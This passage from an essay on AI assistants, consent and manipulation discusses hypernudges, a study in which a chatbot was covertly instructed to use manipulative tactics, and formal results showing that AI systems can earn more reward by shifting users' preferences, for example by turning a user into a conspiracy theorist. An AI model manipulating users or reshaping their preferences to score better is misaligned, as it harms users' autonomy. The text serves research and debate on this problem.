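A canteen puts the fruit at eye level for everyone. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a newer kind of steering a "hypernudge", which Carroll and colleagues describe as nudging made dynamic and pervasive by large amounts of data. An assistant could learn that Bridget tends to answer questions about her sister after nine in the evening, ask one then, and try something else if she stopped answering. This makes both of the safeguards on nudging harder to satisfy. A diner can learn to reach past the fruit, but Bridget would find it harder to get used to an assistant that adapts whenever her behaviour changes.

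Personalised nudges are also less transparent. Koralus points out that if one person sees a warning about sugar and his neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about in public. If everyone got different nudges, they might share only a general notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as useless as the cookie banners on European websites.

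Personalisation could also spare people nudges they don't need or want, an advantage Koralus takes seriously. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for example, have little effect on people with poor self-control, whom they are supposed to help, and more effect on people who don't need them and dislike them. But Koralus argues that people would hardly buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, so such nudges make sense only if someone else controls the assistant. That underestimates how willing people are to restrain themselves. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on their own apps, and many might welcome an assistant that enforced them.

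Koralus's larger worry is about independent judgement. He thinks people who refuse AI help may be unable to cope with the number of decisions modern life requires, while people who accept it everywhere may end up living by what he calls "autocomplete for life". People partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant that frames most of a person's decisions could therefore shape the criteria she uses to judge them, including the criteria she uses to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

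Koralus also argues that societies learn through many people trying different things and responding to what happens, as they do in markets and science. This lets them correct mistakes and adapt when the world changes. A central system that steers everyone builds in one model of how the world works, and gives people fewer chances to find out where that model is wrong. A pension default may be good advice today and bad advice after the economy has changed, by which time many employees will have lost the habit of thinking about pensions. Koralus would rather have AI systems that help people inquire for themselves by asking them good questions, as Socrates did.

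This argument is about what could happen, and it is strongest against a few centrally controlled systems that advise people on nearly everything. Someone with several competing assistants would have more chances to notice that one's advice reflected a peculiar view of life. Koralus also cites research that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If ordinary nudges do so little, hypernudges may also have little effect, although a system that talks to a person every evening has far more opportunities to influence them than a pension form does.

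### When the nudge changes the judge

The words "as judged by themselves" are easy to apply when a person judges by the same standards before and after the nudge. An employee who always meant to save for retirement but never got round to it will approve of automatic enrolment both before and after it happens. People who set limits on their phone use approve of those limits in advance and usually have no reason to change their minds.

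The changed Bridget, however, judges herself better off, because her assistant presented decisions as chores and after two years she sees them that way. A second assistant could have presented each decision as useful practice and encouraged her to work things out with her sister. After two years with that one, she might have come to love deciding things for herself, and she would judge herself better off for having used it. Both assistants would pass the test, even though they steered her in opposite directions. Each might fail if it were judged by the Bridget the other had produced.

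So no one can use the test to decide which assistant to build. Worse, a developer that wanted to be sure of passing could build the assistant to change the standards Bridget judges it by, and the more thoroughly it changed them, the more likely it would be to pass. The test was supposed to stop designers from imposing their own idea of a good life on other people, but here Bridget adopts the designer's idea before anyone asks for her judgment.

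In a 2018 comment on the phrase, Sunstein acknowledged that when people's later preferences depend on how they were nudged, the test doesn't give a single answer without further work. He suggested looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. The first suggestion lets someone other than the chooser decide, which the phrase was meant to prevent. The second is more promising, because people like the informed Bridget, who tried life with and without the assistant, could show what others might want if they thought about it. But Bridget likes her garden more than making decisions, and other users may not.

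A simpler test would let the Bridget who installed the assistant be the judge. This works well if she asked for the change. Carroll and colleagues observe that someone can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get her more interested in mathematics. If she later loves mathematics, her earlier self has no complaint. But a strict rule that the person's earlier self must approve would also condemn many happy accidents, such as a man picking up a taste for opera from his neighbour's radio. The neighbour wasn't trying to change him and wouldn't need his permission to play the radio. It is harder to excuse an assistant that works on one person every day for two years.

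### Does manipulation cancel consent?

If Martin's app did manipulate him, it may have wronged him without invalidating his decision to stay. A salesman who flatters a customer into buying a more expensive coat has behaved badly, but her purchase is still valid. A surgeon who gets a signature by lying about the risks of an operation, however, does not have valid consent.

Critics of manipulative technology often assume that if it manipulates people, it also costs them their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* calls this a conceptual mistake and criticises Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in particular for making it. Someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology costs people their autonomy needs its own evidence. Martin may be a good example. He recognises the guilt trip, finds it rather touching, weighs it against when he has to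 get up, and stays. Twenty minutes of conversation is not a large risk, so by Feinberg's standard his choice is probably voluntary enough. But he agreed only to more conversation. The guilt trip came before he agreed to anything, and he may have a complaint about that even if he has none about the conversation.

Philosophers have studied deception more closely than other things that can cancel consent. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Tom Dougherty argues that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong if the truth would have been a deal-breaker for her, even if the deception is about something others would find trivial, such as one's job. On his view, people permit only what they intend to permit, so a woman who is unwilling to sleep with a soldier hasn't consented if she sleeps with one who told her he was a gardener.

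On Dougherty's view, whether the hooked Bridget consented depends on whether the tuning would have been a deal-breaker for her. If she would have turned off the evening messages on learning that the developer had tuned them to bring her back, she didn't consent to them; otherwise, she did. This respects the differences between people, but it has a drawback. If all that matters is what she intended to permit, an honest misunderstanding should cancel her consent as completely as a lie. For example, a man who would never knowingly let a supporter of a rival football club cut his hair wouldn't have consented to a haircut from a barber who, unknown to him, supported that club.

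Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum agree with Dougherty that such deception invalidates consent but reject his explanation. In *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), they separate what a person has to understand to give consent from what the other party has to disclose honestly. The person consenting may need to understand fairly little, chiefly what she is permitting and that she can refuse. But if the other party uses deceptive disclosure to control her decision, that control invalidates her consent. On this view, the man in the barber's chair has consented as long as the barber didn't lie to him about football to get his business.

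This seems closer to how people treat contracts and medical treatment, and it emphasizes the developer's conduct. If the developer told Bridget that the messages were meant to support her, when it had tuned them to increase return visits, it can't rely on her agreement. If it told her nothing, whether it can rely on her agreement depends on whether it owed her an explanation, and a developer that deliberately exploits her loneliness probably owes her one.

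The two views lead to different conclusions when the manipulation is unintended. Suppose the model found the evening question by itself and the developer never noticed. On Dougherty's explanation, Bridget can still say that she never permitted it, because what she permitted depends on what she was willing to accept. On Bromwich and Millum's view her complaint is weaker, since nobody deceived her. They could perhaps say that a developer, like a drug company, has to find out what its product does to people before asking them to agree to it. Otherwise, customers' consent would be better when the developer knew less about its product.

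Manipulation without a lie is even harder to judge, because guilt and good timing can influence people without giving them a false belief. The most plausible position is that such manipulation cancels consent only when it makes a real difference to the decision and the stakes are high enough for that difference to matter. On this view, a guilt trip that keeps Martin up for twenty minutes would wrong him slightly, if at all, and his consent would still be valid. A guilt trip that kept him from leaving an app he had been trying to give up for a year might cancel his consent.

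### Would telling people put it right?

If the problem is that people don't know how an AI system is influencing them, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated, so disclosure might make the influence harmless.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure on 488 Americans who went to a chatbot for advice in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use manipulative tactics to move people towards a harmful belief. About half of the participants saw an interface that labelled the tactics as they appeared, explained how they work and named the aims they might serve. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't see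 the interface.

That is a large effect, and it counts against the idea that people are helpless when a machine tries to influence them. The disclosure group also trusted the chatbot less and thought it less ethical. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, though by less than their opinion of its ethics. Still, they didn't resist much, showing no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenging the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Both groups became, on average, about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, even though the chatbot had moved one group a long way and barely moved the other. Asking Bridget how confident she is therefore wouldn't reveal whether anything had steered her.

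The experiment shows what very good disclosure can do in a single conversation. Smith and colleagues knew which tactics the chatbot was using because they had told it what to do, and they had no commercial reason to play them down. A company would have to discover its own model's tactics and then point them out to customers while they were working. When the researchers tested an early version on 12 people, they rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation, and some found it overwhelming. They preferred short labels under the messages. A paragraph in the terms of service would presumably do much less than disclosure during the conversation.

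Commercial explanations also tend to leave out important information. Facebook tells users why they are seeing an advertisement, for instance because they have looked at posts about hair care, but Graff points out that it doesn't explain the timing. He imagines a better notice that tells Alice her activity suggests she wants more active evenings. If she thought about it and agreed, she would be acting on a real reason. But the feed could still keep targeting her when she feels insecure and leave her with no evenings for French.

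A person can also know about an influence without permitting it. Carroll and colleagues say that someone who is aware of an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced. Coercion seems too strong a word for Martin's situation, since he can see the guilt trip, resents it and could close the app at any time. He is still under pressure, and a label saying "guilt trip" would not relieve much of it. A setting that let him turn such replies off would do more, and if he left them on after reading what the setting did, the company could fairly say that he had agreed.

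For the changed Bridget, the timing of the notice would matter more than its wording. Suppose it said that people who use this assistant tend to start seeing decisions as chores. That might have put her off on the first day, when she still valued working things out for herself, but after two years she would probably see it as a reason to use the assistant.

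## How can a system change the preferences it then satisfies?

In the changed history, Bridget's assistant gave her what she wanted and also changed what she wanted, although nobody had tuned it to increase use. A developer that only wanted to satisfy its customers could cause this, because a system can raise a person's satisfaction by serving the preferences she has or by giving her preferences that are easier to serve.

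Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in 2019 that an AI system trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to influence people so that they become easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. In training, soothing people's worries about their health raised their satisfaction more than urging them to eat well did, so the assistant soothes Alice's worries and orders her fast food when she asks for it. She ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

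### A model of a user who changes

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. It has four parts: the situations the world can be in (*S*), the actions the system can take (*A*), a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation (*T*), and a reward function that scores every step (*R*). The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score over *H* steps, a number called the horizon.

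The reward function in this model never changes. If it represents a person's preferences, the model assumes that she will always judge the same event in the same way. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers everything about a person that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function. The rule *T* becomes:

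*T*(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

A transition function gives the probability of each possible next situation and cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action. Because the person's cognitive state determines how they score outcomes, an action that changes it can change how they score everything that comes after.

θ, a person's cognitive state, is defined very broadly. It has changed even when someone turns down breakfast because she has just eaten, though nobody would say her values had changed. Carroll and colleagues accept this breadth because the methods developers use to learn people's preferences can't reliably separate those preferences from hunger, bias or false belief. They leave open which changes should count as changes of preference.

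Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state a person could reach. Someone then has to decide which state's standards the system should optimise for.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can choose whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self if the system later stops. Bob's current self never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, and scores each showing at −100. His conspiracy-theorist self always wants to see it and scores each showing at +100.

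Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first showing costs 100 points, because he still has his original preferences, and each later one earns 100:

Total from influencing Bob = −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

Carroll and colleagues describe a second example as mathematically identical to Bob's. Going by that example, leaving Bob alone earns 10 points a step, or 10*H* points over *H* steps.

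| Steps (*H*) | Influencing Bob | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |
| 24 | 2,200 | 240 |

From the third step on, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The same policy would be best if leaving him alone earned nothing.

Bridget can take Bob's place, with each step lasting a month. At first she hates it when the assistant settles a quarrel with her sister for her, and scores that month at −100. Then she comes to see quarrels as chores and scores every later month at +100. Over two years, the assistant earns 2,200 points, compared with 240 for one that left her quarrels to her. The numbers are invented, but if anything they overstate the points the assistant would lose by influencing her. The changed Bridget approved of each step when she took it, so the assistant would have had no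 bad first month to make up for.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, so their argument doesn't rest only on the numbers they chose. It covers cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences, nothing is random, and she can't change back. If the system can get a higher average score per step after changing her than the best it can get without changing her, by any fixed margin, then over a long enough horizon the best policy always changes her. For example, if changing her lost the system 1,000 points but then gained it two extra points a day, it would recover the loss in 500 days. The theorem doesn't show that a real system would find such a policy, and real people can often change back.

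The system can even gain by doing something that the person opposes both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially gives the system 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives 25 points for leaving her alone and 20 for influencing her. She still prefers to be left alone, but she now scores both options higher. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last earns 185. This is the purest case of Russell's worry, because the system gains only by making her score more generously. An assistant that gradually lowered Bridget's expectations of advice would be doing much the same.

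### Would looking less far ahead help?

Influencing Bob brings no net gain over one or two steps, so an obvious remedy is to train systems to look only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps with some kinds of influence. A system can't learn a plan that takes a hundred steps if its training covers only ten, and it has little incentive to give up reward now for a gain that comes after those ten.

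Looking less far ahead can also encourage influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A system that counts only the next click will use the headline, whereas one that counts a year of clicks may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for building a habit in the user, which a system looking one click ahead would never learn to do.

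It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Although it considered only one choice at a time, the length of a session depends on everything the system recommends later, and the predictions came from logs of sessions the system had shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its latest logs, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session. They add that real recommenders are messier and that users change in the meantime, so nobody knows how closely this describes an actual product.

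The developer of Bridget's assistant might therefore truthfully say that it only chooses the next reply, but that would offer little reassurance if the developer scored each reply by whether she was still subscribing three months later.

### Whose preferences should count?

If the horizon can't solve the problem, perhaps a better choice of judge can. Write *R*(θ, *t*) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step *t*. The three most natural totals are:

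- Real-time reward, Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*), scores each step by the preferences she has at that step.
- Initial reward, Σ *R*(θ₀, *t*), scores every step by the preferences she had at the start.
- Final reward, Σ *R*(θ_H, *t*), scores every step by the preferences she has at the end.

Real-time reward is the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that plan ahead come close to optimizing it, because they add up clicks, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Adding up scores this way only makes sense if a point from the earlier Bob is worth exactly as much as a point from the later one, and nothing in the model determines how to compare them. Defenders of real-time reward can say that if the scores are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist and it is squeamish to object, but their argument depends on treating the points as equal.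 If the earlier Bob learned how the system would add up the scores, he could protect himself by scoring the first showing at −10,000, and the later Bob could respond by scoring each of his showings at +10,000.

Final reward is even more permissive. If the system influences Bob throughout, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences even the first showing scores +100. Influencing him therefore increases the reward from the first step, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to training chatbots on people's comparisons of replies, since a reply can flatter or mislead people before they judge it.

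A system that optimizes initial reward judges outcomes by the preferences a person had at the start, so it gains nothing by changing them, but it can gain by keeping them from changing. It would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers, its best policy is to influence him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from Charlie when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again every year might not help, because someone the system has kept from changing will repeat his earlier answer.

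A system that optimizes initial reward, scoring a person's life by the preferences they started with, can even push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. His assistant gets him writing, and he finds that he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by his original ambition.

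Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | What scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her preferences at that step | It pays to give her preferences that score higher |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | It can lock them in or leave her miserable |
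| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Her present preferences, looking one step ahead | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
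| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen in advance as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The last of these, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that could be improved for one self without making another worse off. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. Bob's two selves agree on much less, so the only policy allowed is to leave him alone.

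This rule may be less restrictive for an ordinary assistant than Bob's case suggests. Bridget's selves disagree about who should handle her quarrels, but they could all welcome help with a holiday. An assistant that booked the holiday and stayed out of the quarrels would satisfy the rule. However, under the rule every possible self has a veto, including selves the assistant would never produce. The more ways a system could change someone, the more likely it is that at least one of the resulting selves would object to any given action.

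Each of the eight objectives either allows influence that the person may not want or risks making the system too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues use very simple examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count. For example, a friend who had promised to keep Alice off junk food would probably remind her of the promise once or twice, then let her eat the burger.

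### The same numbers, a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge and scores it at −100. But if the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic, and she then scores every nudge at +100, even one given while she is tired.

Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to get Diana off the couch, although she might reasonably say that this is none of its business. Any rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two alike, so if it is right to influence Diana and wrong to influence Bob, the rule gets one of them wrong. The mathematics alone therefore can't settle which changes are legitimate.

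One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a fuller model would include it. A fuller model might include, for example, the fact that the system deceived Bob but only told Diana something she already knew. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could list everything that matters. They also mention one specific omission, which is that people in their model score what the system does but can't directly score the change from one set of preferences to another.

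People often have views about changes to their preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, as when someone with a prejudice wishes she didn't have it. A preference-change preference is about how a person comes to have them. For example, someone might be happy to become a vegetarian after reading about farming, but not because an app had influenced her without her noticing.

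Adding these views to the model could separate Bob from Diana. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Franklin and colleagues also describe an argument by the philosopher Ben Colburn that a hidden influence on preferences undermines autonomy, because the person can't correctly understand why she has them. Colburn's argument would permit learning and deliberate work on one's own character. The changed Bridget might fail his test despite having thought about every step. If asked why she sees decisions as chores, she would probably say that they are tiring, not that her assistant had talked about them that way for two years.

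But a system that can change preferences may also change people's views about how their preferences should change. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to be more independent wouldn't be decisive either. Whether the earlier or the later Bridget has the authority to judge the change is a question about consent, which designers can't answer by choosing a reward function.

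### From incentives to simulated users

All of this concerns incentives. It doesn't follow that a system can change its users, or that it has.

Researchers first looked for an answer in simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) considered a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score well by predicting better, which is what the developers want, or by changing which users it has and what they are like. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that a change in training can reveal it. A system that has never acted to change its users might therefore start doing so after a seemingly unrelated change to its training.

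In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh built a simple simulation of media recommendation and used it to train a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Without being told to, the algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences for content.

The following year, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect such changes before a system reaches the public. Their method learns from data how users' preferences develop, predicts how a new recommender would shift them, and compares the prediction with shifts the researchers defined as safe. In their simulation, recommenders penalized for straying from the safe shifts stayed significantly closer to them than unpenalized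 ones. With real users, a company could check the method's predictions only against users' behavior. Somebody would also have to define the safe shifts, which raises the same problem as the case of Bob and Diana.

These studies show that a system can learn through ordinary training to shift people's preferences if those preferences are easy enough to shift. They don't show whether real people's preferences are that easy to shift, because simulated users change only in the ways their programmers allow.

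Franklin and colleagues give a reason to think that reliance might shift preferences without any persuasion. They propose that what people do affects what they can do, and that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. If so, the more often Bridget let the assistant word her messages, the worse she would become at wording them herself and the less she would like doing it, so she would hand over still more. An assistant could start this process just by being helpful. Franklin and colleagues draw on psychology research from before chatbots were common and offer the proposal as a preliminary framework, not a finding about AI.

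### What happened when people switched their feeds

The best evidence about real people comes from experiments on social media feeds, though these measure political opinions more often than preferences about the feeds themselves. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*, those users spent less time on the platform and saw different posts, but their opinions stayed the same.

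That is evidence against the idea that opinions change with the feed from week to week. But the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment began, and as a Nature Asia press release pointed out, such studies couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views. If it had, turning it off might have come too late to make a difference.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by switching an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, and paid them to stick to it. Some of the 4,965 people who completed the study had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could compare the effects of the two switches.

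Switching on X's feed algorithm increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports no significant effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues move more easily than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change.

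Switching the algorithm off, unlike switching it on, had almost no effect on opinions, probably because the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began to follow those activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following such accounts after the algorithm was off. The activists' posts therefore still appeared in the chronological feed, which consists of posts from accounts the user follows.

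The study is often summarised as showing that the effect persists after the algorithm is switched off, which is partly an inference because the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The people whose opinions moved had been using the chronological feed, while those whose opinions stayed the same when the algorithm was switched off had been using the algorithmic one, as 76% of participants had. These groups might differ in other ways. People who chose a chronological feed may be more easily swayed by an algorithm because they aren't used to one, and long-time users of the algorithmic feed may have had settled opinions all along. Persistence is the more plausible explanation, given the accounts people kept following, but a study that turned the algorithm on and then off for the same users would be better evidence.

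The study also does not show that changing people's opinions raised the score X's algorithm was trained to maximise. Gauthier and colleagues studied the feed from outside, without the company's cooperation. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they attracted clicks, or because somebody at the company wanted it to. Either could shift opinions as a side effect, even if people with the new opinions were no easier to please than before. To support Russell's worry, a study would have to show that the system scored higher with users whose opinions had shifted, and that training had favoured the shift for that reason. The simulations show both, but only for invented users.

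The evidence on chatbots has a similar gap. Kirk and colleagues' trial measured a change in what people wanted: a month with a warm chatbot left them more interested in having an AI companion. But the researchers had set the chatbot's warmth by hand, so the trial couldn't show whether a company's training would have produced the same warmth. No experiment on a real product has yet linked a company's incentive to change its users with an actual change in them.

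For the argument from consent, the accounts people followed matter more than the size of the shift in opinion. Users voluntarily followed the activists, one small choice at a time, and those follows still affected what they saw after they switched off X's algorithm. Being able to stop, which defenders of AI reliance often point to, therefore did not give these users the feed they would have had without the algorithm.

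## Can being satisfied afterwards make the consent good?

The hooked Bridget and the changed Bridget are both now glad to have the assistant. A defender of the argument from consent could therefore say it hardly matters that neither knew at the start what two years with it would do to her.

This reply runs into the bootstrapping objection. If the assistant produced Bridget's contentment, her contentment can't show that she was right to accept the assistant. Similarly, if a hypnotist puts a stranger into a trance without asking and tells him to be glad about it, the stranger's delight when he wakes up doesn't show that he agreed.

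The objection is partly about evidence. Bridget's contentment is evidence that she was right to accept the assistant only if she would have been less likely to be content had she been wrong. Suppose half of an assistant's new users are right to accept it, judged by the values they hold on the first day, and 90% of that half are content two years later. If 90% of the other half are content too, learning that Bridget is content leaves the chance that she was right at 50%. The chance rises to 60% if only 60% of the other half are content, and to 90% if only 10% are. Satisfaction is therefore good evidence when a product leaves its users able to be dissatisfied with it. Critics who dismiss what real users say need a reason to think those users would have been satisfied even if accepting the product had been a mistake.

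Even well-founded satisfaction isn't consent. Feinberg's theory implies that the young smokers' later regret doesn't make their choice to smoke any less voluntary. If so, later approval can't make a choice voluntary enough when it wasn't at the time. Companies therefore can't prove that people consented by showing that users are happy.

Approval can still affect what the developer owes Bridget. If the hooked Bridget found out how the developer had tuned her assistant and said she didn't mind, she would have waived her complaint, much as people forgive a friend who borrowed a coat without asking. Her present contentment isn't a waiver, because she doesn't know there is anything to forgive. A waiver is also a choice, so it has to be voluntary enough. The changed Bridget could hear the whole story and sincerely waive her complaint, but she would be judging it by values she got from the assistant.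 Whether that spoils her judgement depends on what makes a change of values acceptable.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, without her noticing. Elster contrasted them with wants that people change on purpose, as a Stoic does when she trains herself to need less, and with wants that change because people have learned something. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to give the person her options back and see whether she wants them again, as the fox probably would if he could reach the grapes.

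The hooked Bridget resembles the fox. She stopped minding that she no longer made decisions only after she had got out of practice at making them. Someone could test this by helping her practise for a few months, until making decisions was easy again. If she then wanted to make her own decisions, her contentment had been sour grapes.

Elster's theory fits the changed Bridget less well. She could still make decisions well when she began to see them as chores, so her values didn't change to suit a lack of options. Even after a few months of practice, she might well hand everything back to the assistant. The theory also can't be used to condemn every preference that adapts, because a man of fifty who has stopped longing to play football for his country is better off for it, even if he never noticed the longing fade.

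### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that doesn't depend on how a preference arose. In a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't guide what he does, while the other is glad to have it and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to guide what she does, and he later held that how she came to endorse it makes no difference.

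Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply much the same idea to recommender systems in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They call something a "guilty pleasure" if a person likes it but wishes she didn't, and a "righteous pleasure" if she likes it and approves of liking it. They argue that a system can't distinguish welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones by what caused them, because some people are happy to have their tastes changed. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, since he feels he is missing out. A recommender would serve him well by getting him to like mushrooms, and badly by continuing to show him steak because he had always clicked on it.

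For the hooked Bridget, leaving things to the assistant began as a guilty pleasure. The guilt has gone, but she still thinks people should make up their own minds, so she doesn't fully endorse the way she lives. For both the informed Bridget and the changed one, leaving things to the assistant is a righteous pleasure. Frankfurt's test can't distinguish these two, and Frankfurt would see no reason to distinguish them.

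A system can also shape what people endorse, so the objection to relying on meta-preferences applies here too. Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easily a recommender could do this, but it would probably be harder than changing ordinary preferences. In their example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. An assistant that advises a person every day for two years has more influence than a restaurant and presumably less than an illness.

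Asking whether Bridget approves of her approval doesn't help, because an assistant that had shaped her approval could also have shaped how she judges it. It is more promising to ask what she would want with full information, plenty of time and nobody pressing her. Franklin and colleagues observe that even this depends on a meta-preference, since some people trust what they think after calm reflection, while others feel that their real preferences show in the heat of the moment. An assistant that talked about a smooth week as a success could also have taught Bridget which of these to trust.

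### Would she have resisted?

John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, thinks that whether a preference is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that it is her own if she didn't resist the process that produced it when she paid attention to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. He added that she must be able to reflect on the process without self-deception, and that the process must not have damaged her ability to reflect. Without these added requirements, preferences produced by thorough brainwashing would count as the victims' own, because the victims don't object.

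The informed Bridget passes easily, since she watched the process and went along with it. The hooked Bridget fails if she would have turned off the evening messages once she learned what they were for. If someone had gone through the changed Bridget's conversations with her in her second month and pointed out how often the assistant called a decision a hassle, she would probably have objected, because she still valued working things out for herself. If someone had shown her the same conversations after two years, she probably wouldn't have minded.

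Christman's condition about reflection doesn't settle which of these answers counts, because the assistant left Bridget as able to reflect as before, though she now reflects from different values. One could ask her again every month, so that neither the first Bridget nor the last has the only say. But if her values changed slowly enough, she might accept each month's small change, and the whole series would pass even though the first Bridget would have been appalled at the last.

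Changes for the better can also fail the test. A woman prejudiced against foreigners might gradually lose her prejudice by working beside a man from abroad whom she likes. If she had noticed that working beside him was changing her opinions, she might have asked to move to another desk.

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, argues in her series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or hold back legitimate ones. In her preliminary account, legitimacy depends on self-determination, which roughly means that the person has a real part in directing the change. The prejudiced woman still has that part, because she goes on meeting the colleague at the next desk, talking to him and drawing her own conclusions.

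The changed Bridget chose to hand over each decision, but she had no part in directing the change in how she saw decisions in general, because she didn't know it was happening. On Ammann's account, that makes the change at least suspect. The account counts equally against lock-in, because an assistant that held Bridget to what she wanted on the first day could have stopped her from concluding, for good reasons of her own, that she would rather garden.

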